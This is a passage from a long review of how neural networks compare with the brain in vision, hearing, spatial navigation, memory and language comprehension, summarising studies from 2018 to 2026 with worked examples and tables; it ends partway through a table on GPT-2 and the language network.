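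The patterns differed between areas but were stable from person to person. Of 47 networks, many scored about equally well on the usual measures despite quite different designs and training. With linear maps, the best equalled or exceeded the match between two people. But none reproduced the areas' patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels, scored highest overall on the usual measures but were among the poorer at reproducing the patterns. With a linear map, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. That is useful for prediction, but a model of V1 should not predict higher areas as well as it predicts V1.

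This makes it harder to interpret a pass on the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a network passes if it matches a brain as well as another brain does. Several networks would pass if linear maps were used to compare each brain area separately, but would fail if the relations between areas also counted.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Nobody knows which model of the brain is true, so it is hard to check whether the usual comparisons would find it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, got round this by simulating experiments in which they did know. They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A network predicts the choice from the similarity S of each pair:

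p(a is odd) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

T sets how random the choices are. If a is a teapot, b a dog and c a wolf, the dog and the wolf might have a similarity of 2 and each of the other pairs a similarity of 0. With T at 1, the network chooses the teapot with probability 7.39 / 9.39, or about 79 percent.

Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then picked one network as the "true" model, used it to generate artificial choices as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the data should predict new choices best.

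With 4.2 million artificial choices, the comparison identified the network that had produced them less than 80 percent of the time. With 100,000, a more typical number, it did so less than half the time. The errors were systematic, with a version of CLIP often coming first when another network had produced the data. In a larger set of 30 networks, the comparison identified even the right kind of training, such as labels or captions, only 74 percent of the time.

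This happens because the linear transformation is flexible enough to bring every network closer to the data, which removes some of the differences the comparison is meant to detect. Avitan and Golan could identify the true network more reliably when they restricted the transformation, but all the networks then predicted human choices less well. They tested only behaviour, and the trade-off could be milder or worse for neural recordings. Real experiments are also harder because the true model, the brain, isn't among the candidates.

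### Predicting vision without seeing

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, showed how little a model may need in common with a visual system to predict it. They showed 1,000 photographs to macaques and took recordings of people viewing the same ones. Vision networks received the photographs, but language models received only written captions, five for each picture. The average scores were:

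| Brain area | Vision networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Text predicts activity in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex about three quarters as well as images do. Monkeys have no language, so this can't be because language shapes how they see, which is how some researchers had explained the human result. Conwell and colleagues suggest that language reflects the structure of the visual world. For example, dogs and wolves look alike, and people write about them in similar ways.

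The language models didn't have to recognise anything, because a person had already described each photograph in words. Even so, the result limits what one can infer from a good IT score. A system can get one without any visual input if it represents which things are present and how they resemble one another. The low scores in early visual areas are reassuring, since they show that the method doesn't give high scores to just any large model.

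### What defenders can still claim

None of these results is a reason to return to the models that networks replaced. HMAX and other models of its time predicted IT responses much less accurately, and JIM cannot take a photograph as input. Networks remain the best tools available for predicting how a neuron will respond to a new image, or for designing an image that drives it. Höfling and colleagues accept that ordinary alignment scores may be sufficient for this purpose.

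Defenders can also argue that the differences come from how engineers train networks rather than from the networks themselves. Training on repainted images reduced the texture bias, and adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. Linsley and colleagues used a method they call harmonization, which trains a network to label photographs and to rely on the regions people marked in ClickMe. These networks predicted IT better and responded to adversarial changes more as people do. This supports Op de Beeck and Bracci's (2023) view that networks offer a general modelling framework that researchers can extend, even if today's networks are wrong in many ways.

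A high brain score doesn't show that a network and the brain share a mechanism, and AI won't necessarily become a better model of human vision as it improves. Some networks recognise objects more accurately than people but match activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well than some less accurate networks do, which suggests that there is more than one good way to do the task. When a network does the task differently from people, the people who rely on it will find its mistakes harder to anticipate. For example, a network that has learned to recognise objects by watermarks will do well until it is given pictures without them.

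## Hearing and selective listening since 2018

In 2014, networks trained to recognise objects predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex, and four years later a similar experiment worked for human hearing. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise words and musical genres, then compared it with human listeners and fMRI recordings. Later studies used such networks to investigate why human hearing has its particular strengths and weaknesses. By 2026 a network could also follow one voice among several, which requires attention as well as hearing.

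### A network for words and music

The network received two-second clips of speech or music mixed with background noise, such as a recording of a city street. It had to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a speech clip, or which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. Its input imitated the output of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. Kell and colleagues tried nearly 200 designs and then varied how many layers the two tasks shared. A network that used the same first seven layers for both tasks and then split into a speech branch and a music branch did almost as well as two separate networks. Human auditory cortex may have a similar layout, since brain imaging suggests that speech and music have partly separate regions there.

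The network recognised words about as well as 18 listeners, and the same kinds and levels of noise made the task harder for both. Its accuracy in each noise condition explained 92 percent of the variance in people's accuracy, while a simple measure of how much the noise distorted the sound explained only 37 percent. The network was also roughly as accurate as people on music, but its confusions between genres only loosely resembled theirs. Because these comparisons average over many clips, they show that the same conditions are hard for the network and for people, which is a weaker result than the item-by-item agreement that error consistency measures in vision.

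Kell and colleagues compared the network with brain recordings from eight people listening to 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. The network explained 69.9 percent of the explainable variance in the median voxel of auditory cortex. The standard older model, a bank of filters that measure how a sound's energy varies over time and across frequencies, explained 55.1 percent. A network with the same design but random weights did worse than the filters, so the layered design alone does not account for the trained network's advantage.

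Middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the ears, and later layers best predicted the areas around it. The pattern remained when Kell and colleagues left out speech and music, and the untrained network did not show it. Neuroscientists had disagreed about whether human auditory cortex processes sound in successive stages, so the result was new evidence about the brain as well as a check on the model. But the evidence is indirect. The surrounding areas seem to respond to more complex features of sound, but they may not build those features from the output of primary cortex.

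### Changing the ears and the training sounds

Kell and colleagues offered two explanations for the human-like pattern of performance. The network and the brain might process sound in similar ways, or the task might be so demanding that any system that does it well will do poorly in the same conditions. If the second explanation is right, researchers can find out which demands matter by training networks with different simulated ears or on different sounds, which they could not do with children, and seeing which human-like traits disappear.

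Francl and McDermott (2020; journal version 2022), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization*, used this method to study how people tell where a sound comes from. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and louder than the right. The folds of the outer ear also change the sound's mix of frequencies, depending on its direction and height. Francl and McDermott simulated these cues in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise. According to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, they trained about 1,500 networks and kept the best ten. These ten then located sounds about as well as people do, using recordings made through a mannequin's ears in a real conference room.

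The networks also reproduced the precedence effect. If two loudspeakers play the same click a few milliseconds apart, people hear a single click from the loudspeaker that played first. Researchers had long suspected that this is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive late and from misleading directions. Networks trained in rooms without echoes did not show the effect. Networks trained without background noise, or with artificial instead of natural sounds, still showed it but were less human-like in other experiments. All three groups did worse in the real conference room, so the human-like behavior seems to be useful.

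Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, did the same for pitch. A note with a fundamental frequency of 200 hertz has energy at multiples of that frequency (200, 400, 600 hertz and so on), called harmonics. People hear the same pitch even if the 200-hertz component is missing, which is why a man's voice keeps its pitch over a telephone line that cuts off the lowest frequencies. They are also much better at telling pitches apart when a sound contains low harmonics than when it contains only high ones. Saddler and colleagues trained 400 networks to identify the fundamental frequency of speech and music in noise, and the ten best reproduced both traits. In four of five classic experiments, networks that did the task better also behaved more like people.

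Hearing researchers had argued for decades about which properties of the ear produce these traits of human pitch perception. Nerve fibres from the cochlea fire in step with a sound wave up to roughly 3,000 hertz, and each fibre responds to a limited band of frequencies. When Saddler and colleagues lowered the timing limit to 1,000 hertz or less, the networks became worse at telling pitches apart and less like people. Changing the width of the bands mattered much less. Doubling it had no significant effect on the smallest pitch difference the networks could detect, and halving it improved that difference only from 0.32 to 0.27 percent. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, found that precise timing also makes networks' localisation and speech perception more human-like. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* extends the method to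 hearing loss by training networks on the nerve signals an implant produces.

The training sounds mattered as much as the simulated ears. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. When Saddler and colleagues trained networks on artificial tones with the opposite balance, the networks told pitches apart well from high harmonics and badly from low ones, the reverse of the human pattern, even though their simulated ears were normal. Networks trained without background noise did poorly when the lowest harmonics were missing, probably because those harmonics had always been available in training. Artificial tones in noise also produced human-like results if their energy varied across frequencies as it does in speech and music.

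These experiments explain human traits at what Marr called the computational level, as results of doing a task well with particular ears in a particular environment. They reveal little about the steps the brain takes. They also can't show whether a trait comes from evolution or childhood experience, because training a network doesn't correspond neatly to either.

### Better audio models and the brain

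In vision, brain scores level off as networks become more accurate, but so far hearing looks different. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared a wide range of audio networks. Most predicted responses in auditory cortex better than the older filter model and showed the same match between layers and brain regions that Kell and colleagues had found, but some did much worse. Networks trained to recognise speech in noise predicted brain responses better than those trained in quiet.

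In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 36 models, including newer ones that learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of a recording. They scored each model on six tasks, such as recognising emotion in speech and classifying everyday sounds, and on how well it predicted fMRI responses in two groups of people. Task scores and brain scores correlated at about 0.90. Without the four weakest models, the correlation fell to about 0.70. When they also replaced the fitted map with representational similarity analysis, it was 0.44 in one group and 0.50 in the other.

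The variety of the training sounds seems to matter more than their quantity. One model predicted brain activity less well when trained on speech alone than on music alone or a mixture. Another, Dasheng, learned from 272,000 hours of audio and did well on the tasks, but it predicted brain activity less well than models trained on 11,000 hours or fewer. Pepino and colleagues suspect that Dasheng's training videos, selected for a close link between sound and picture, contained too little background sound.

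In a study of everyday sounds such as coughs and cars, *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) found that models trained on more data were closer to people in both behaviour and brain responses. The best model was about as accurate as people at detecting a sound in scenes of up to five sounds. But people did better than every model with distorted sounds, especially when the researchers filtered out some of the frequencies. This may be because people often hear sounds through walls and windows.

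Hearing may still have a plateau that audio models are not yet accurate enough to reach. The brain test is also narrow, because both groups in the study by Pepino and colleagues heard the same 165 sounds as the listeners in 2018.

### Following one voice among several

When two people talk at once, a network that only recognises words has no basis for choosing whose words to report. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2026) solved this problem with a mechanism suggested by recordings from neurons. When an animal attends to a feature, such as a particular pitch, neurons tuned to that feature fire more strongly, as if their responses were multiplied by some factor. Neuroscientists call this factor a gain, but they did not know whether gains were enough to explain how people follow one voice at a noisy party.

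On each trial, the network first received a cue, two seconds of one person speaking alone. It then received a mixture of the same person saying something else and other voices or noises, and had to name the word in the middle of that person's speech, out of 800. The gains work as follows:

1. The network processes the cue and, at every stage, stores each feature's average activity m over the two seconds.
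2. An S-shaped function g turns m into a gain. Features that were strongly active in the cue get a high gain and the others a low one.
3. When the mixture arrives, the network multiplies each feature's activity a by its gain, which gives a′ = g(m) × a.
4. The network rescales the results to a standard range and passes them through its filters to the next stage, which applies its own gains.

Suppose the cue is a low-pitched voice, which gives a low-pitch feature a gain of 0.9 and a high-pitch feature a gain of 0.3. If a low and a high voice in the mixture each produce an activity of 10, the activities become 9 and 3, and the low voice dominates. Only three numbers set the shape of g at each stage. They were learned together with the network's weights on nearly four million examples, and the network was trained only to get the word right. The "attention" in transformers is a different operation,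 which isn't directed at a particular voice or object.

Griffith and colleagues trained ten networks with different designs and compared their average results with people's. Across 200 experimental conditions, the networks' scores explained 96 percent of the variance in people's scores, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points. Against one competing talker, both the networks and people did better if the two talkers were of different sexes, or if the competitor spoke Mandarin instead of English, the listeners' native language. Whispered speech was easy to understand alone but much harder to follow against another whisper. Both the networks and people also did better when the voices came from different directions, even when the separation was an illusion created with the precedence effect.

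Like people, the networks sometimes reported the competing talker's word, and both did so more often when the competitor was louder or of the same sex as the target. The networks made these mistakes even though their attention can't wander, so some of the mistakes are probably unavoidable when two voices have similar features. People made slightly more of them than the networks, perhaps because their concentration sometimes lapsed.

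To check whether the gains themselves mattered, Griffith and colleagues trained several other versions:

| Version | Variance in human scores explained | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains at every stage | 96% | 7 |
| Gains only on the input | 92% | 13 |
| Gains after the rescaling instead of before it | 87% | 17 |
| Cue as an extra input, without gains | 86% | 16 |
| Gains only at the last stage | 45% | 22 |

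The researchers acknowledge that a larger network without built-in gains could probably learn the same behaviour from enough data, so the table supports gains as an explanation but does not prove that the brain uses them. Activity inside the networks provides some further evidence. Although the gains acted at every stage, the target voice stood out clearly from its competitor only in the later ones. Recordings from people show a similar pattern, with attention strengthening the response to the chosen voice mainly outside primary auditory cortex.

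Researchers can run far more tests on a network than on a person, so Griffith and colleagues tried every combination of positions for the two talkers. Moving the competing voice to the side helped the network a great deal, but moving it up or down by the same angle hardly helped. Earlier studies of vertical separation in people had given mixed results, and the researchers knew of none that had compared the two directions in the same setting. They made that comparison with 33 listeners, who also benefited much more from horizontal separation. This is probably because hearing a sound's horizontal direction depends mostly on differences between the ears, whereas hearing its height depends on how the outer ear changes its frequencies, and a second voice may easily obscure those changes.

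The networks also needed only a small sideways separation when the target was straight ahead, but a much larger one when it was off to the side. An experiment with 28 listeners confirmed this prediction as well. In both experiments, people began at about the networks' level and then improved with practice, perhaps because they got used to the room. The networks could not improve because their weights were fixed. Even so, the two correct predictions are better evidence for the model than its matches to known results, because nobody could have designed it to fit effects that had not yet been measured.

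### What the models leave out

The attention model can follow only a voice it has just heard. A person can also act on an instruction such as "listen to the woman on the left", try harder when the room gets louder, and refine their idea of a voice as they listen. Griffith and colleagues attribute some of this flexibility to executive control, which their model lacks. The model shows how attention might take effect once a person has chosen a voice, but not how the person chooses it. In Fodor's division of the mind, that choice would belong to the central systems, not to a perceptual module.

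The other networks are narrow too. The pitch networks received 50 milliseconds of sound at a time, too little for a melody. The localisation networks could not use head movements, which help people tell front from back, and could output only one location. The word-recognition networks could do their task without representing what any word means. Most of these networks also learned from huge numbers of labelled examples, which children do not receive.

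A network can match people in these experiments and still differ from them in the way that metamers revealed in vision. Feather and colleagues also tested auditory networks in their 2023 study, and people could not recognise the metamers from those networks' late layers either. A network may therefore make errors like people's when there is noise or competing voices, yet classify two sounds as the same word when a person hears a word in one and only noise in the other.

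## Navigation and memory since 2018

A vision or hearing network responds to the picture or sound it has just received. Animals also have to keep track of things that are no longer in front of them, such as the way home or what happened yesterday. In mammals, navigation and memory both depend on the hippocampus, most of which H.M. lost, and on the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Since 2018, networks have reproduced some of the striking activity in these areas, and researchers have argued about how much of the resemblance comes from the task and how much from the researchers' design choices.

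### Place cells and grid cells

A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in one spot, or sometimes in any of several. A grid cell, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, and a rat has only a handful of these. All the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another.

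Grid cells seem to help with path integration, working out where you are by adding up your own movements, as you might when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing one type of receptor disrupted mice's grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

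A small example shows why a lattice suits this job. Suppose an animal walks down a corridor marked off in steps, and two modules of grid cells track its position, one with three cells and one with four. In each module the cells fire in turn, one per step, then start again. If we number the cells and steps from 0, cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second are active at step 7, because the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4 are 1 and 3. Everywhere in the corridor, a step forward moves each module on to its next cell. These seven grid cells distinguish 12 positions, whereas seven place cells with one spot each could mark only seven. A third module of five cells would raise the 12 to 60.

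### Grids in trained networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to report its position in a simulated room from its speed and direction. They added noise and penalised high activity, because firing uses energy in a brain. Some units came to fire at places that formed a lattice across the room, while others fired along a wall or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal cells do. The wall units appeared first in training. Young rats show the same order, with border cells at about two weeks and mature grid cells at about four. But in a square room the network's lattices were rectangular, whereas rats usually have triangular ones even in a square box.

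Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. The network had a layer of 512 units just before the output, and the researchers silenced a random half of them at every step, a common technique called dropout. In this layer, 129 units had roughly hexagonal activity patterns, whose spacings clustered around three values, each about 1.5 times the one before, much like a rat's grid-cell modules. The team retrained the network 100 times and found a similar share of such units each time, but found none when they trained it without dropout or a similar constraint.

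The researchers then built the network into an agent that searched virtual mazes for a goal. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the grid layer and used it on later attempts as a description of where to go. It reached goals more often than a human expert and took shortcuts as soon as doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored description cut the agent's average score to 126, compared with 152 when the researchers silenced other units. The grid-like units therefore helped the agent navigate, whether or not they were good copies of grid cells.

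### Where the grids came from

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defended the general approach in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, but found that the most grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. That network's estimates of its position also became inaccurate when its simulated path went beyond the edge of the training room.

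Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons by preventing negative firing rates and giving the simulated place cells in the target output a centre-surround shape, so that each cell was active at its own spot and suppressed in a ring around it. In their theory, a map of a unit's activity is a sum of waves across the floor, and the suppressed ring makes waves of one length the most useful for producing the target. Many mixtures of those waves do equally well if firing rates can be negative. If they can't, the best mixture combines three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which together peak at the points of a triangular lattice.

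In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that the grids came from the training target, not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs, training methods and targets. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but fewer than a tenth of these had even one possible grid-like unit. Networks trained to output coordinates, or place cells with a simple bump of activity, didn't develop grids. Grids required a specific centre-surround target, and they appeared readily when its width was 12 centimetres but much less often at 11 or 13.

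Real place cells have no suppressed ring, and they vary in the size and number of their spots. When Schaeffer and colleagues added this variation to the targets, the networks tracked their position just as well but developed no grids. The networks that developed grids had only one module, whose spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from such networks if biologists hadn't already discovered them.

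In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) said that grids had appeared exactly where their theory predicted. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, thought this conceded the main point, because the theory concerns the shape of the target, and a network with no information about movement develops grids from the same target. They also disputed the prediction itself, since grids developed only occasionally in networks trained within the range where the theory allows them. In one dense search of that range, only one setting did as well as the preferred target, and it did so in only one of three otherwise identical runs.

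The critics were right that training on path integration does not by itself produce grid cells. Their result is also a warning about brain scores. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues had found that networks of this kind predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a linear map more to work with. They measured this variety with the participation ratio:

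PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, but if one has 97 percent of the variance and the others 1 percent each, the ratio is only 1.06. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better, and other groups found the same relation in monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is only a correlation, but it could explain how a network scores well without sharing the brain's code.

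### Path integration is necessary but not enough

After reviewing the whole dispute, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that three requirements together explain grid cells. The code must identify positions accurately, it must allow path integration, and it must respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. They write the second requirement as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the activity at position x and W(Δx) is a set of weights that depends only on the movement Δx. The same weights must work from every starting point, like the rule for stepping along the corridor. They then calculated the best code when neurons are scarce:

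| How position is read from the code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear readout | Cells with several irregular spots | Several grid modules |

The readout matters because recognising step 7 in the corridor means checking that two particular cells are active together, which a weighted sum can't do. With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in every case. Models without path integration can also produce hexagonal lattices, but these point in different directions, unlike those in a real module. On this account, path integration explains why the lattices in a module line up, and Schaeffer and colleagues were right that something more must explain the rest. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge without being built in, their own and one from Schaeffer's group.

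The agreement about what grid cells are for doesn't extend to how they work. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that when units were removed from a trained network, path integration depended on the band-like units, not the grid units. According to *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), each band unit tracks movement along one direction and passes the result to the grid units. Recordings from rodents instead support a circuit in which cells tuned to both grid position and direction of movement shift the grid pattern. Chu and colleagues suggest that the brain may also use bands, but these networks don't yet meet the standard for a mechanism match.

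Grid cells may also do less in animals than in the models. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) reports recordings from mice that had to navigate by tracking their own movements. The grid cells' pattern shifted within a single trial to line up with an object that mattered for the task, so the cells did not keep one fixed map. Drift in the cells' directional signal predicted the animals' mistakes.

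### Separating a space from its contents

Someone who arrives in an unfamiliar city with a grid of streets already knows that four left turns lead back to the start. They only have to learn which buildings are where. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built a network, TEM for short, that keeps these two kinds of knowledge apart. It moves through an environment and tries to predict what it will find next:

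1. It holds a code g for its position in the structure, and each movement updates g through weights specific to that movement.
2. It uses the new g as a cue to search its memory for anything it has stored at that position.
3. From the retrieved memory it predicts what it is about to observe.
4. It then receives the actual observation x, combines g and x into a single pattern p, and stores p after this one exposure.
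5. During training, prediction errors slowly adjust the weights that all environments share. The stored patterns belong to one environment only.

Suppose TEM starts at a library, then goes north to a bakery, east to a school and south to a park. It can predict that going west from the park leads to the library, even though it has never taken that step. The four moves cancel out, so its position code returns to the starting value and retrieves the library. The same method works when the movements are relations. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026) lists social hierarchies and transitive inference among the problems TEM addresses. Given that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, TEM can infer that Ann is taller than Carl.

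After training, units in g resembled grid cells and other entorhinal cells, and units in p resembled place cells. The grid modules are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers had divided g into modules before training. TEM's prediction about place cells is better evidence. When a rat enters a new room, its place cells start firing in new spots, apparently at random. In TEM, a place cell's firing depends on both the position and what is there, so its new spot should tend to be one where the grid cells connected to it also fire. Whittington and colleagues found this relation in existing recordings from rodents.

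TEM combines a position with its contents much as Smolensky's networks combined a role with its filler. Like Lake and Baroni's network, it transfers only the kinds of structure it was trained on.

### The link to transformers

TEM's memory turned out to be closely related to attention, the operation at the core of a transformer. If TEM has stored patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, a cue q retrieves

(p₁·q) p₁ + (p₂·q) p₂ + …

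where p₁·q measures how similar the first pattern is to the cue. Retrieval therefore returns a mixture of memories, weighted by similarity. Attention also returns a weighted mixture. It compares a query q with a key k for each earlier word, then mixes the corresponding values v:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / [exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …]

With similarities of 4, 1 and 0, TEM's rule gives the best match 80 percent of the total weight, while attention gives it 94 percent because it takes the exponential of each similarity.

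*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), presented at a conference in 2022, makes the connection exact for a modified transformer. In this transformer, queries and keys contain only positions, and values contain only contents. It computes positions from movements, whereas an ordinary language model gets them from word order. It developed spatial patterns like those in the brain. The paper claims a mathematical relation between transformers and models of the hippocampus, not between transformers and the hippocampus itself. That relation would become evidence about the brain only if TEM were shown to be right.

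### Recalling events in order

People who hear a list of words and then recall them in any order usually remember the last few especially well. This is the recency effect. There is also an order effect: after recalling one word, people tend to continue with a neighbouring word, more often the next than the previous one. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a standard model of human recall, explains both by a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

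cᵢ = ρcᵢ₋₁ + βfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the pattern for word i, and the context c keeps a fading trace of earlier words. In a simplified version with ρ = 0.8, β = 0.6 and unrelated words, the overlap between two contexts shrinks by a fifth for each position they are apart, which produces recency. At the end of a ten-word list, the current context has an overlap of 1 with the context of the last word, 0.51 with that of the seventh and 0.13 with that of the first.

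Recalling word 5 brings back its old context, which overlaps by 0.8 with the contexts of both word 4 and word 6. It also brings back the word's own pattern, which overlaps by 0.48 with the context of word 6 but is absent from that of word 4. If the two cues count equally, the average overlap is 0.64 for word 6 and 0.40 for word 4, so recall tends to move forward.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared CMR, a model of human memory, with induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue earlier patterns. If a text mentions "Dr Patel" and later says "Dr", an induction head makes "Patel" more likely. Another head first stores with each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds a word whose record matches the current word and copies that word. Similarly, in CMR a word brings back its earlier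 context, which leads to the next word.

A perfect copying head would attend only to the next word. Ji-An and colleagues found that many heads in trained language models also attend to other nearby words and favour later ones, as people do. These heads were often in the middle and late layers. Disabling them made the models worse at learning from the text in their input, so the heads seem to contribute to that ability.

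The parallel is weaker for recency. In CMR, old words fade because the context drifts, but a transformer can attend to any word still in its input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models used facts at the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle, which resembles human list recall. But a year later, Google's Gemini 1.5 could find a planted fact almost anywhere in a million tokens, which no person could do after one reading.

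### A network in place of a brain lesion

Vision networks have also helped with a question that neuroscientists disagreed about for decades: whether the perirhinal cortex serves only memory or perception as well. This area is part of the medial temporal lobe and lies between the ventral stream and the hippocampus. People with damage there took tests in which they had to pick the odd one out of several pictures. All the pictures stayed in view, so there was nothing to remember. They failed some of these tests but passed others.

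In 2021 Tyler Bonnen, Daniel Yamins and Anthony Wagner used an object-recognition network to estimate what the ventral stream could do without the perirhinal cortex. They gave it the pictures from 30 published experiments and excluded the experiments that couldn't settle the question. On the rest, the network performed much like people with perirhinal damage, and healthy people did better than both. In a new experiment, healthy people also did better than a linear readout of recordings from monkeys' high-level visual cortex.

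Experiments on monkeys seemed to contradict this, because removing the perirhinal cortex had not impaired their perception. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (Bonnen et al., 2023) found that the network predicted the choices of monkeys with and without a perirhinal cortex. The ventral stream was apparently enough for the tasks the monkeys had done, so their success doesn't show that the perirhinal cortex has no role in perception.

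This argument depends on the network being a fair substitute for the ventral stream, but such networks explain only about half of the variance in IT. A better network might solve the harder tasks and so stop resembling a damaged brain. The comparison with monkey recordings is important because it doesn't rely on the network.

### Learning something once and keeping it

People can hear a new colleague's name once and remember it for years without forgetting anyone else's. This is hard for neural networks because they store everything in the same weights. The past-tense network of 1986 began to get irregular verbs wrong when many regular ones were added to its training. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a more extreme case. Their network learned to add one to a number, then lost nearly all of that ability while learning to add two. They called this catastrophic interference.

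In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem by using two memory systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly and keeps it separate from others. It then replays the event many times, mixed with older memories, so that the cortex can learn it slowly without losing what it already knew. This would explain why H.M. kept many old memories but could form almost no new ones.

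A language model also has a fast and a slow form of learning, but normally nothing connects them. It can use a fact that appears once in its input, and training has stored a great deal in its weights, but a conversation does not change those weights. To work around this, commercial assistants save notes as text and add them to later inputs. Notes work better for names and preferences than for skills, which H.M. could still learn but which are hard to write down.

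In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it stores new facts in its weights. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, and by 71 percent when they trained only a small set of added ones. When they instead used a model with a large table of memory slots, and changed only the slots that the new facts used unusually often, it learned the facts equally well and its score fell by 11 percent. Keeping memories separate evidently helps, as the 1995 theory suggests, but an 11 percent loss would soon add up in a system that learned every day. In November 2025 researchers at Google presented Hope, a network whose parts update at different speeds. It did better than standard transformers of similar size on language tests, but those tests did not come close to covering years of accumulated experience.

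*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a transformer resembles the hippocampal formation more than a whole brain, because it connects separate items and retrieves them from partial cues. Engineers now use the same design for text, images and sound, whereas the hippocampus is one part of the brain. But the patient H.M. could speak and reason without most of his hippocampus, so a transformer that does these things must do more than a hippocampus does. Attention by itself also can't form new lasting memories, the ability H.M. lost, because it keeps nothing once the input is gone.

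## Language comprehension since 2021

Understanding a sentence depends mainly on brain areas outside the hippocampus, which is why H.M. could still hold a conversation. Since 2021 researchers have compared those areas with large language models. The match looked almost perfect at first, but later tests showed that much of it came from how researchers had split their data and from features as simple as the number of words in a sentence.

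### The brain's language network

The language network is a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Its position varies between people, so researchers locate it in each person with a short scan. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and the network consists of the voxels that respond more to the sentences. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) notes that the network does not respond this way to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas lose language but can keep their ability to do mathematics, reason and understand what others are thinking.

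To predict the next word well, a language model needs some of the knowledge that comprehension requires. After "the keys to the cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is". A model can predict this reliably only if it matches the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun, "cabinet".

### A nearly perfect score

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. The simplest models gave each word the same list of numbers in every context. The largest version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, matched the recordings best overall.

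| Recordings | Task | Noise ceiling | GPT-2's normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain, 5 people | Reading 52 sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI, 5 people | Listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% |

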